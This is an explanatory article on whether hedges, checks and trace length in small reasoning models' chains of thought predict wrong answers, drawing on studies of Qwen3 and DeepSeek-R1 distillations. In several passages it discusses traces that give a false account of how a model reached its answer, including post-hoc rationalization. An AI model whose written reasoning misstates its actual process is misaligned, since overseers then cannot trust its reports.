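# Self-doubt in the reasoning traces of small language models, and what it shows about their errors and uncertainty

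## What is a small reasoning model, and how is its trace compared with its errors?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Researchers call this reasoning the trace, or chain of thought. Graders normally mark only the final answer. Traces tend to be long and full of self-doubt, including hedges like "maybe", announcements of checks, and retractions of steps just written. In a growing number of experiments, researchers test whether this self-doubt is informative about the final answer, and whether the trace records how the model reached that answer.

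Many of these experiments use small models, which in this literature have from 0.6 billion to about 14 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Models of this size fit on a laptop or, at the low end, a phone. They make more mistakes than large models, and their weights are public, so anyone with modest hardware can collect thousands of traces and compare them with the models' errors.

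### From prompt to trace to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, write the rule as

$$y^{k+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y^{\le k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{\le k}$ is everything the model has written so far, and $p$ gives a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when the model produces a special end token.

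A reasoning model produces its thinking and its answer in the same way, with no separate component for thinking. It is trained to write a marker that opens a thinking block, fill the block, write a closing marker, and then answer. In Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the user can switch the reasoning off by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the reply. The model then answers directly, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a similar way to cut a trace short, by halting the reasoning at a chosen length and inserting a sentence saying that time is limited. The model then answers from what it has written so far, although nobody trained it specifically to do so.

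The trace can influence the answer because the model samples each answer token based on both the question and the whole trace. But it might not, since a model could in principle determine its answer from the question alone, regardless of what the trace says. Because sampling is random, asking the same question twice usually produces two different traces and sometimes two different answers.

The trace below is invented and much shorter than a real one. The question is how many pens a school has left if it buys 7 boxes of 12 and gives away 15.

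| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| 7 boxes of 12 pens makes 74 pens. | A step, containing a slip |
| Hmm, maybe that is too low. | A hedge; "maybe" is a hedge marker |
| Let me verify: 7 × 10 is 70 and 7 × 2 is 14, so 84. | A check; "let me verify" is a verification marker |
| So 74 was wrong. There are 84 pens. | A reversal |
| 84 − 15 = 69. | A step |
| 69 | The final answer |

The self-doubt in this trace consists of the hedge, the check and the reversal. The term means text that questions earlier text, and doesn't imply any feeling behind it. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, caution that treating "maybe" and "wait" as signs of a model's uncertainty risks attributing a human mind to the model. This trace also ends in the right answer, although a reader who counted hedges would have marked it as suspect.

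Real traces are much longer. When Arora and Zanette asked a 7-billion-parameter model what 1+1 is, it generated more than a page of text before answering. The same model averaged about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems, and got about 93% right. The 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged about 5,200 tokens and got about 84.5% right.

### Where small models get the habit

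One source of the habit is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied it to a large base model that had seen no worked examples of reasoning in this stage of training. For each question the program sampled 16 attempts and gave each a reward $r_i$. It then computed how far each attempt stood above or below its group:

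$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The reward gave equal weight to a rule-based check of the final answer and a check that the reasoning was inside its designated markers.

During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages of reflection. The reward did not depend on that word, so it presumably spread because attempts containing it did better. The reward also did not depend on whether the word was apt, so a model could earn full marks while expressing doubts that corresponded to nothing in its computation.

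Most small models were trained by a cheaper method, distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one, in this case its reasoning traces. DeepSeek released several models distilled from R1, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. According to Arora and Zanette, these models went through one round of distillation and no reinforcement learning of their own. They therefore first learned to write "wait" by imitating R1's traces.

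A small model trained on a larger model's reasoning traces can learn their style without learning to reason as well. Before DeepSeek released its student models, Arora and Zanette tried distilling a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model into models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The students wrote much longer traces, with what looked like more advanced reasoning, but scored worse on competition mathematics than the ordinary models they had started from. This was one failed attempt, and DeepSeek's more polished version of the procedure worked well, but it is still a reason for caution in treating a small model's careful-sounding trace as evidence of skill.

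Qwen3's small models were first trained on text generated by larger Qwen3 models, with and without reasoning. In a second phase, each small model generated its own responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities at every position towards those of a larger teacher model. The Qwen Team compared this second phase with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same version of the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while training on the teacher's probabilities raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

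Either way, the training makes doubt and self-correction more common in the text. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models across 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also take images. Depending on the benchmark, the reasoning models expressed doubt or confusion in 25% to 85% of their responses, against 4% to 28% for the ordinary ones. They corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55%, against 3% to 15%.

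### The models in the experiments

Much of the evidence on small models comes from Qwen3, the DeepSeek-R1 distillations and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano 4B. The Qwen Team's own tests give a rough idea of how much these models differ in performance. The scores are percentages, and the AIME column averages 64 attempts at each question.

| Model | AIME 2024, reasoning on | AIME 2024, reasoning off | MATH-500, reasoning on |
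|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.7 | 3.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 13.4 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 25.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 29.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3 | 31.7 | 96.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | – | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | – | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | – | 93.9 |

Writing a trace first roughly triples the AIME score at most of these sizes, so the trace plainly helps on hard problems. The table also shows why the choice of benchmark matters for any study of errors. Qwen3-8B gets fewer than 3% of the MATH-500 problems wrong, which leaves few errors to predict. Qwen3-0.6B gets nearly nine in ten AIME attempts wrong, so always predicting "wrong" would be quite accurate.

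Newer models have since come out. Google released Gemma 4 12B in June 2026, and Gangwar's *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (2026) describes it as built for machines with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released the first small-to-medium model of its Qwen4 generation. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them at a time, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), and a compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card. WATTBA's *Open AI-model laat een slimme assistent taken uitvoeren op je eigen telefoon* (2026) reports that a Chinese group, OpenBMB, has released a similar model for phones and PCs, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B. The Qwen and MiniCPM models each have more than 14 billion parameters in total but do less computation per token than many models below that size, so "small"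 increasingly refers to how much computation a model needs to run.

Researchers have been slower to move to newer models, so findings about small models' traces are still mostly about models from 2025. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, from October 2026, used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as test models, and Nyandwi and colleagues used Qwen3-4B for their most detailed analyses.

### Three ways to be marked wrong

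Suppose the grader of the pens question expects the number 69 inside a box, as is usual in mathematics tests. A model can fail in three ways. It can put a wrong answer, such as 59, in the box. It can write "there are 69 pens left" without the box, which is the right answer in the wrong form. Or it can keep rechecking its work until it hits the limit on output length, and give no answer.

An automatic grader may score all three as zero. DeepSeek-AI asked for the final answer in a fixed format so that a simple rule could check it, but such a rule can miss a correct number in the wrong place. The same can happen when the required form is a single option letter or valid JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. Format compliance is whether the output follows the required form, which is separate from whether the answer is correct.

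Researchers also treat the failures differently across studies. In one comparison, Arora and Zanette capped the output at various lengths and gave any unfinished response a score of 0. Nyandwi and colleagues dropped the small number of responses that their software could not parse. An unfinished trace can therefore count as an error in one dataset and be absent from another. This matters when studying whether long traces go wrong, because if every trace that reaches the limit scores zero, the longest traces in the dataset are automatically counted as wrong.

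### Measuring whether doubt picks out errors

Researchers test whether a feature of a trace predicts errors by giving each answer a score for that feature and checking whether wrong answers score higher than right ones. The score might be the number of hedge markers or the length of the trace in tokens. It might also come from the model's stated confidence, which is the probability or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is, reversed so that low confidence gives a high score.

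The usual summary is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a plainer meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. If $W$ is the set of wrong answers, $R$ the set of right ones and $s$ the score,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|R|} \sum_{w \in W} \sum_{r \in R} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_w > s_r] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_w = s_r] \right)$$

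If two wrong answers have doubt scores of 5 and 2, and three right answers have scores of 1, 2 and 4, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one.

| | Right, score 1 | Right, score 2 | Right, score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, score 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, score 2 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The entries add up to 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. A score unrelated to errors would give about 0.5, and one that ranked every wrong answer above every right one would give 1. A value well below 0.5 would mean that the supposed sign of doubt tends to accompany right answers.

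AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling them all doesn't change it, so it can be used to compare a token count with a percentage. Devic and colleagues prefer it partly for this reason. If a model answers "very likely", researchers can score that as 0.90 or 0.99 without changing the AUROC, as long as the phrases stay in order.

Calibration is a different property. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record: of the answers to which it gives 80%, 80% are right. The common measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

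$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \right|$$

Devic and colleagues point out that a model can have an ECE of 0 even when its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model gives 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right, all its answers fall into one bin, where its confidence matches its accuracy, so the ECE is 0. But every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied on confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

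The opposite can also happen. Suppose another model, also right 70% of the time, states 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, because every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one. With bins ten points wide, all its answers fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 97.8% and the accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is about 0.28. Anyone who took its percentages at face value would trust it far too much, but they could still find every error by reviewing the answers with the lowest confidence first.

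Neither measure shows why a feature correlates with errors. If hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers, length will have a high AUROC even if longer traces are no more likely to be wrong than shorter ones on the same question. Some studies therefore sample several traces for each question and compare them.

### Predicting errors and recording a process

A high AUROC shows that some feature of the trace predicts errors. It does not establish that the trace records how the model produced its answer, since a feature can predict errors without being part of such a record.

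Trace length is the clearest example of a measure that can predict errors without describing a process. Devic and colleagues found that token count was a useful predictor of errors in reasoning models of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Words of doubt are easier to misread because they look like a description of the model's computation. The invented trace reads as if the model reached 74, doubted it, and corrected it to 84. That may be what happened. But 84 may also have been available in the model's internal computation from the start, with the slip and correction appearing only because the teacher's traces are full of them. The passage would then be a false account of how the model reached its answer. Counting such detours would still help a reader find errors if traces containing them ended in wrong answers more often than others.

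The reverse can happen too. A model might work exactly as its trace describes, using each written step to produce the next, and still make its mistakes in confident arithmetic with no "maybe" nearby. Its trace would be accurate but would give no warning of the errors.

The two questions also call for different experiments. To test the trace as a predictor of errors, researchers only need to collect traces, grade the answers and compute a score. To test it as a record of the model's reasoning, they have to intervene, either by altering the written steps to see whether the final answer changes or by adding a hint to the prompt to see whether the trace mentions using it. Some also train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations and compare its output with the trace.

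Reading the trace more carefully is no substitute for these tests. Nyandwi and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-4o, label traces for "post-hoc rationalization", meaning reasoning built backwards from an answer already chosen. They gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the smaller model's output, but not the computation that produced that output. This method can identify traces that read like rationalizations, but it would miss cases where the model chose its answer first and then wrote a convincing derivation.

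## Are longer traces more often wrong?

In most reasoning models that researchers have tested, wrong answers tend to follow longer traces. The tendency is strong enough that counting tokens identifies errors about as well as asking the model how confident it is. Researchers agree less about the cause. Hard questions might produce both the long traces and the errors, the training algorithm might reward long wrong answers, or small models might copy a long style of writing that they cannot keep accurate.

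### How well length ranks errors

Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. The datasets covered trivia, science, medical exams and general knowledge, and one involved guessing from census data whether a person's income is above a threshold. All six models descend from Qwen2.5, an older Alibaba family, so each could be compared with an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

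Depending on the prompt, the models stated their confidence as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, or as five guesses with a confidence for each. The researchers ranked the answers by stated confidence, by trace length, and by the sum of the two after putting them on the same scale. The table gives the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter models, averaged over the ten datasets.

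| Model | Confidence asked for as | Stated confidence | Trace length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | Phrase | 0.620 | 0.557 | 0.619 |
| | Number | 0.605 | 0.570 | 0.612 |
| | Five guesses | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.634 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | Phrase | 0.664 | 0.688 | 0.709 |
| | Number | 0.664 | 0.695 | 0.712 |
| | Five guesses | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.663 |
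| OpenThinker3-7B | Phrase | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.643 |
| | Number | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.660 |
| | Five guesses | 0.638 | 0.596 | 0.644 |

With the number prompt, a random wrong answer from the Nemotron model has a longer trace than a random right one about 70% of the time, which makes length a useful but far from reliable sign of error. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning models did somewhat better, with averages for length between 0.65 and 0.76. Length also helped identify wrong answers when the prompt asked only for an answer, not for confidence, scoring 0.678 for Nemotron and 0.633 for OpenThinker3.

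The scores vary widely around these averages. For Nemotron with the number prompt, length scored 0.801 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but 0.512 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where it was nearly useless. The runs also stopped at 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so unfinished traces may account for part of the link between length and error.

In the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, response length was a weak predictor of correctness. On one set of factual questions, length had an AUROC of 0.439, meaning that longer responses were slightly more often right. Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training changes how length relates to correctness.

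Althoubi (2026) disputes this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, along with two Olmo reasoning models and two of Google's Gemma 3 models. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The highest score came from Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi says had no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the results to answer format. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where some problems need far more writing than others, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

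Two of the four "non-reasoning" entries are Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off, which doesn't undo its reasoning training. This weakens the comparison, since only the two Gemma models can show what happens without that training. They are still enough to show that length can be a strong signal without it when the task requires writing out the steps.

### Hard questions

Difficulty alone could produce numbers as high as these. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, of which a model gets 90 right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 30 right. Suppose also that traces for hard questions are always longer than traces for easy ones, but that length is unrelated to correctness within each group. The AUROC of length over the whole test is then 0.81. Anyone using length to find wrong answers would only be picking out hard questions, and could not tell which answers to those questions were wrong.

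Devic and colleagues checked this on 10,000 mathematics problems from DeepMath, a dataset that gives each problem a difficulty level based on ratings by GPT-4o. OpenThinker2-32B's correct answers had longer traces at higher levels, so difficulty does affect length. But within each level, length still distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than chance, so the rated difficulty can't fully explain the link between length and errors. Difficulty could still explain it, because two problems that GPT-4o rates as equally hard may not be equally hard for the model being tested.

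Comparing several traces for the same question controls for the question's difficulty. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), the researchers generated 16 traces per question and subtracted the question's average length and average score from those of each trace. The differences show whether a trace was longer than usual for that question and whether it scored better than usual. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong drop out of the comparison, because all their traces have the same score.

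Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar but simpler comparison in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*. They sampled five solutions per question from six reasoning models, including the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter distillations of DeepSeek-R1, on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. For each question with both right and wrong solutions, they averaged the lengths of the two groups separately, then averaged across questions. Right solutions were shorter on average in every model and on every benchmark, and the gap was larger in weaker models such as the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Truncation is probably not the main cause of the gap, because the output limit was 32,000 tokens and raising it beyond 16,000 had brought only small gains on AIME.

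The effect within a question is modest, however. The longest of the five solutions was on average about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy differed much less. Zeng and colleagues also tried choosing the shorter of two attempts at each question, which raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 24.0% to 27.6% and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 58.9% to 60.4%. On the science benchmark, the smaller model gained only 0.1 points.

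Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, looked more closely at two models of 1.5 billion parameters, the R1 distillation and DeepScaleR, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is taken. They sampled ten answers per question, sorted them from shortest to longest, and computed the accuracy at each rank.

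| Model | Benchmark | Mean tokens, right answers | Mean tokens, wrong answers | Most accurate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 667 | 842 | 4th shortest |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 | 2nd shortest |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 | 2nd shortest |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 | Shortest |

The mean lengths mix easy and hard questions, so they exaggerate the effect of length itself. An output limit of about 8,000 tokens also affects the means. Wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000 tokens, which suggests that many of those traces reached the limit. The last column compares answers to the same question. In three of the four cases, accuracy rose and then fell as length increased, so the shortest answer was not the best choice, but the best one was always in the shorter half.

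He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found a similar curve in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and showed which questions produce it. They measured each trace against the right answers to the same question,

$$z = \frac{L - \mu_{\text{right}}}{\sigma_{\text{right}}}$$

where $L$ is the trace's length and $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{right}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of right answers. On questions that a model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked at or just below $z = 0$ and fell off on both sides. On easier questions accuracy stayed high at almost any length, with a slight drop for the longest traces. On harder ones it stayed low at every length.

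Difficulty explains much of the link between trace length and error, but not all of it. When a model solves a problem only some of the time, unusually long and unusually short traces are both more likely to be wrong. A simple token count misses the short failures because it ranks the shortest trace as the most likely to be correct.

### A training rule that goes easy on long wrong answers

Another possible cause is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. An attempt's advantage $A_i$ is positive if it beat the average of its group and negative if it fell short. In the standard version, which He and colleagues write out in full, the algorithm then divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Without the terms that limit how far the model can move in one update, the quantity to maximize is

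$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{A_i}{L_i} \left( \rho_{i,1} + \rho_{i,2} + \cdots + \rho_{i,L_i} \right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $L_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in attempt $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the attempt.

If a wrong attempt has an advantage of −1 and is 500 tokens long, each token receives a penalty of 0.002. At 2,000 tokens, the penalty per token is 0.0005. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong attempt less than each token of a short one. Dividing the advantage by length also favours short right attempts, because each of their tokens receives a larger reward. Over many updates, this could produce a model whose right answers are short and whose wrong answers are long, regardless of how difficult the questions are.

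The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by $L_i$. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and ran the resulting models on their ten datasets. The average AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO. The signal grew by about the same amount without the division, so the division cannot be the whole cause.

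The choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO does seem to affect the most extreme traces. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, wrong answers from the GRPO model had a median length of 836 characters but a mean of 2,846, because a minority were very long. With Dr. GRPO the median was 1,093 and the mean 1,314. Right answers were still shorter, with a mean of 1,003 characters.

This is a single experiment with a small effect. Either kind of training raised the AUROC of length by about 0.03, compared with a difference of about 0.13 between the ordinary Qwen2.5 model and Nemotron when the prompt asked for a number. All six reasoning models in the main experiment learned from R1's traces, directly or through another model, and could have inherited a habit of long wrong answers from R1's own training. Devic and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for one of them, Skywork-OR1-32B, whose developers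 used a version of GRPO without the division but started from a model already distilled from R1.

### Forking tokens

The explanation that Devic and colleagues favour has to do with the points where a trace could have gone several ways. The entropy of the model's probabilities $p(v)$ for the next token $v$,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If three tokens are equally likely, it is 1.10. A forking token is one that tends to appear where the entropy is high. In Skywork-OR1-32B, the average entropy was 1.19 at "wait" and 1.16 at "maybe". Many other forking tokens have no obvious connection with doubt, among them "Yeah", "Another" and "People".

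For each model and dataset, the researchers took the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy and counted how often they appeared in each trace. They also looked for the token among the 50 whose count best identified wrong answers. This table shows the average AUROC over the ten datasets.

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Trace length | Count of 50 forking tokens | Best single forking token |
|---|---|---|---|
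| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.579 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.724 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.702 |

The best single token was usually "maybe" or "perhaps" in the reasoning models. The scores in the last column are inflated because the researchers chose the best token for each dataset after seeing which answers were wrong. But a fixed list of six words ("maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or") scored 0.733 for OpenThinker2, nearly as high as the 0.738 for length in the same runs.

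Counting these words gives nearly the same result as measuring length because the two rise together. In the two reasoning models in the table, the median rank correlation between length and the number of forking tokens was above 0.8 across datasets. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that the number of times "wait" appeared grew almost linearly with solution length.

Devic and colleagues suggest that uncertainty increases both the number of forking tokens and the length of the trace. An unsure model reaches more forks, and each fork can open another line of reasoning, which makes the trace longer. But the two would also be correlated if long texts contained more of every common word. Althoubi tested whether hedge words add any information beyond length. In Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a count of hedges such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" had an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi statistically removed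 the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. In OpenThinker2, adding length to the count of forking tokens raised the AUROC only from 0.738 to 0.739.

These results are consistent with the idea that forks make traces long, because controlling for length would then remove the effect of the forks too. But the results do mean that a high score for a count of doubtful words is not evidence that the words themselves carry information. For this reason, some researchers now report how well an uncertainty score works with and without a control for length, as Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) do in *U-Space*.

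### Small models that learn to write at length

None of this explains why the weakest models often write so much. One answer comes from *Through the Valley*, in which Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine ordinary models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on long, correct mathematics traces written by DeepSeek-R1. They used six amounts of data, from 8,000 to 220,000 traces, and tested each resulting model on AIME, AMC (another school competition) and MATH-500.

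Qwen2.5-0.5B got 14% of the problems right before this training. After 8,000 or 16,000 traces, it scored well below that and wrote much longer responses. It partly recovered with more data, reaching 11% after all 220,000 traces. Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to about 6% after 8,000 traces, then recovered to 15%. Larger models lost less accuracy and recovered sooner. Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly passed its original score after 32,000 traces. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%, then passed its original score after 16,000 traces.

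The Qwen models picked up the style of the traces before the skill. After training on only 8,000 traces, the share of their responses containing self-reflection, such as rechecking or reconsidering a step, rose from under 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, responses with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without it.

Luo and colleagues think the extra length then causes errors, because each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. If every step is right 99% of the time and no mistakes are corrected, a 10-step solution is right about 90% of the time and a 100-step solution about 37%. To test this without the complications of real mathematics problems, they wrote 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations each. After training on 8,000 long traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these fell by 30%, while its average response grew from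 about 600 tokens to 3,600. In one example, a smaller model given the same training repeatedly restated the same equations and still made arithmetic mistakes.

The arithmetic test is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, because the training changed the models in other ways besides making them wordier. The researchers also updated the model on 8 traces at a time in the smallest run and 128 at a time in the largest, at the same learning rate, so some of the damage at 8,000 traces may come from noisier updates.

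Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) offer a separate check in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They trained models on either long solutions from a reasoning model or short solutions from an ordinary model, using the same 7,500 problems for both. They then averaged each model's scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student model | Trained on long traces | Trained on short solutions |
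|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |

Models with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, while those with 7 billion or more did better with long traces. In Meta's Llama models, the switch came between 3 and 8 billion. Li and colleagues found that the tokens most affected by the training were mainly words of style, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

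These experiments compare differently trained models, so they don't show that the longer traces of any one model are more often wrong. They do explain how a small model can come to write thousands of tokens of apparent deliberation on problems it cannot solve. Training can also overcome this problem. When Luo and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model on 128,000 long traces and then applied reinforcement learning, it ended up more accurate than the same model given reinforcement learning alone, and its responses became shorter.

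Penalizing length doesn't reliably solve the problem either. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that subtracted points for long responses. Responses got shorter at first but grew again later in training, mostly because wrong ones were getting longer. The researchers suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

### Where length stops being informative

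Trace length is worst at separating right answers from wrong ones on datasets where a model is usually wrong. Across the ten datasets of Devic and colleagues, the AUROC of length rose with the model's accuracy, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74 in the three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models for which they report it. In both 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, length had its lowest AUROC on SuperGPQA with every prompt the researchers used, between 0.489 and 0.533. The 32-billion-parameter models got fewer than half of that dataset's questions right. Devic and colleagues note that other researchers found the same weakness on a dataset where models scored below 10%.

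Traces stop getting longer with difficulty once a problem is too hard for the model to solve. Su and colleagues compared MATH problems that neither of their models solved in ten attempts with problems that only the R1 distillation failed to solve. The distilled model averaged about 6,500 tokens on the first group, which is presumably harder, and 7,400 on the second. Its longest traces came on problems just beyond its ability, and on the hardest ones it often gave a wrong answer sooner.

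Guessing adds a limit of its own on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$. Nothing in a lucky guess distinguishes it from an unlucky one, so even an ideal signal can do no better than a coin toss between the two. Althoubi works out the highest AUROC that any signal from the model's own output can reach:

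$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

The first term is the share of right answers that the model reached without guessing, which an ideal signal would always rank above wrong answers. The second is the share that were lucky guesses, which the signal would rank above wrong answers half the time. Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on a four-option science test where guessing gives 25%. That implies it answered 18% of the questions without guessing and that 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses, so the ceiling is 0.735. On such a test, a low score for trace length may be due as much to guessing as to anything in the traces.

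How well length predicts errors also varies between models of the same size and ancestry. Length's AUROC averaged 0.695 for Nemotron-7B with the number prompt and 0.625 for OpenThinker3-7B, although both models are built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on R1's traces. On MedQA, the two AUROCs were 0.801 and 0.611. Performance also varies by benchmark. In all eight of Althoubi's model configurations, length's AUROC was lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220. In six of the eight, it fell more than that of any other signal Althoubi measured.

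## Do words of doubt in a trace predict a wrong answer?

In most of the reasoning models researchers have checked, words of doubt are more common in traces that end in wrong answers. The share of hedged sentences predicts errors poorly, but a few particular words predict them better. In Qwen3-4B, the number of hedges relative to the number of checks predicted errors better than either trace length or stated confidence.

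### Words that go with errors

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) uses traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. Both models correctly answered about 70% of the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH and about 9% of 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many fields.

For each common word, the researchers divided the accuracy of the answers whose traces contained it by the model's average accuracy on the benchmark. A value of 1 means that those answers were as accurate as the average.

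| Word in the trace | R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | R1, Humanity's Last Exam | Claude, Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complexity | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| hard | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| probably | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

R1 averaged 72.5% on Omni-MATH, so a value of 0.42 means it was right only about 30% of the time when its trace contained "guess". The values for Humanity's Last Exam are much less certain, with margins of 0.2 to 0.3 either way, because the models gave few right answers. These words predicted wrong answers more reliably than any word predicted right ones.

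Some of the words that went with errors have nothing to do with doubt. The 25 strongest include "positions", "combination" and "four". These words may go with errors because they are common in counting problems, as both models scored about 20 points lower on discrete mathematics than on algebra.

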